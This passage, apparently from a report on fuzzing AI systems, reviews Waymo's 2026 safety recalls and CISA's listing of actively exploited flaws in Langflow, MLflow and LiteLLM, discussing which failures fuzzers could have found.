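The clearest example of a wrong decision is Waymo's flood recall of May 2026, which covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that approached a flooded section of a road with a 40-mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The perception model could have passed a test on its own, because it had detected the danger. As a temporary remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from driving where and when such floods were likely.

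The construction-zone recall, filed in July, covered 3,871 vehicles and had mixed causes. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into construction zones, so these were prediction errors as well as safety violations. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said these cars had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The update therefore changed recognition and priorities, and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

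The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports two more recalls in November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871 vehicles rather than Hale's 4,488. By Waymo's account, the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries, but California's regulator acted anyway, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

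A Waymo car injured a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* describes the injuries as minor. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Whether the driving system was at fault depends on whether the car could have seen the child sooner or should have been driving more slowly.

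The two NHTSA filings from 2026 trace the recalls to events on public roads and do not mention fuzzing. A fuzzer with the right scenes and rules could have found some of these failures. The Bay Area failures may have needed both cones and another hazard, and fuzzers are good at searching for such combinations. But DriveFuzz's scenes have no closed lanes, school buses or deep water, so its developers would have to add them, along with rules such as "do not enter a closed lane". Fuzzing might be even more useful after a repair, because it could vary the scenes in which the cars had failed and check whether the update worked beyond the original cases.

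### AI software that attackers have used

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In 2026 it added several in software for building and running AI applications, including one in Langflow, a tool for assembling agents and other language-model applications. Particle.news' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline* reports that anyone could send Langflow a request containing Python code, and the server would run it without requiring a login or using a sandbox. Attackers began to use the flaw within about 20 hours of the public advisory and stole files containing keys.

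CISA added another Langflow flaw in August. According to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), an attacker without an account could combine several of the server's functions to run code. *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* (Paganini, 2026) gives the flaw's score as 9.8. The formula above produces the same score for a simple network attack that needs no account and causes high losses of all three security properties.

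Two other entries involve software that handles models and requests. Paganini (2026) describes the MLflow flaw in *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, and ThaiCERT describes the LiteLLM flaw in *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities*.

| Product | What it does | What the flaw allows | CVSS score | What a fuzzer could check |
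|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow (August entry) | Builds language-model applications | Running code | 9.8 | Whether harmless test code runs |
| MLflow | Manages machine-learning projects | Making the server send web requests | 9.3 | Whether the server contacts a test address |
| LiteLLM | Passes requests to different language models | Running system commands | 8.7 | Whether a harmless test command runs |

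All three are security vulnerabilities in ordinary code, and none requires a model to make a wrong prediction. The catalogue doesn't record who discovered a flaw, so it doesn't show whether a fuzzer found any of them first. AgentFuzz and VIPER-MCP look for these types of flaw, but they do so through an agent's tools. A fuzzer for these products would have to send requests directly to the server, and for the August Langflow flaw it would also have to try several functions in sequence. A crash oracle would probably miss all three, because the server can carry out the attacker's request without crashing.

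CISA's catalogue is incomplete. Garrity counts 28 flaws in AI products among the 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers used two of the 28, both in Langflow, to steal credentials, install cryptocurrency miners and try to reach other machines, but CISA had listed neither when the report appeared. In September, CISA added more flaws in AI infrastructure, including another in LiteLLM, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

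VulnCheck's list of exploited AI products for those six months also includes Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own computer, and Ray, which spreads computing work across many machines. It does not include TensorFlow, PyTorch, vLLM or SGLang, in which fuzzers have found many flaws. Many of the products known to have been attacked are web-facing tools that hold passwords and keys or can run code. An attacker may have little reason to look for a memory error in a library operator when a single web request to another product can run a program.
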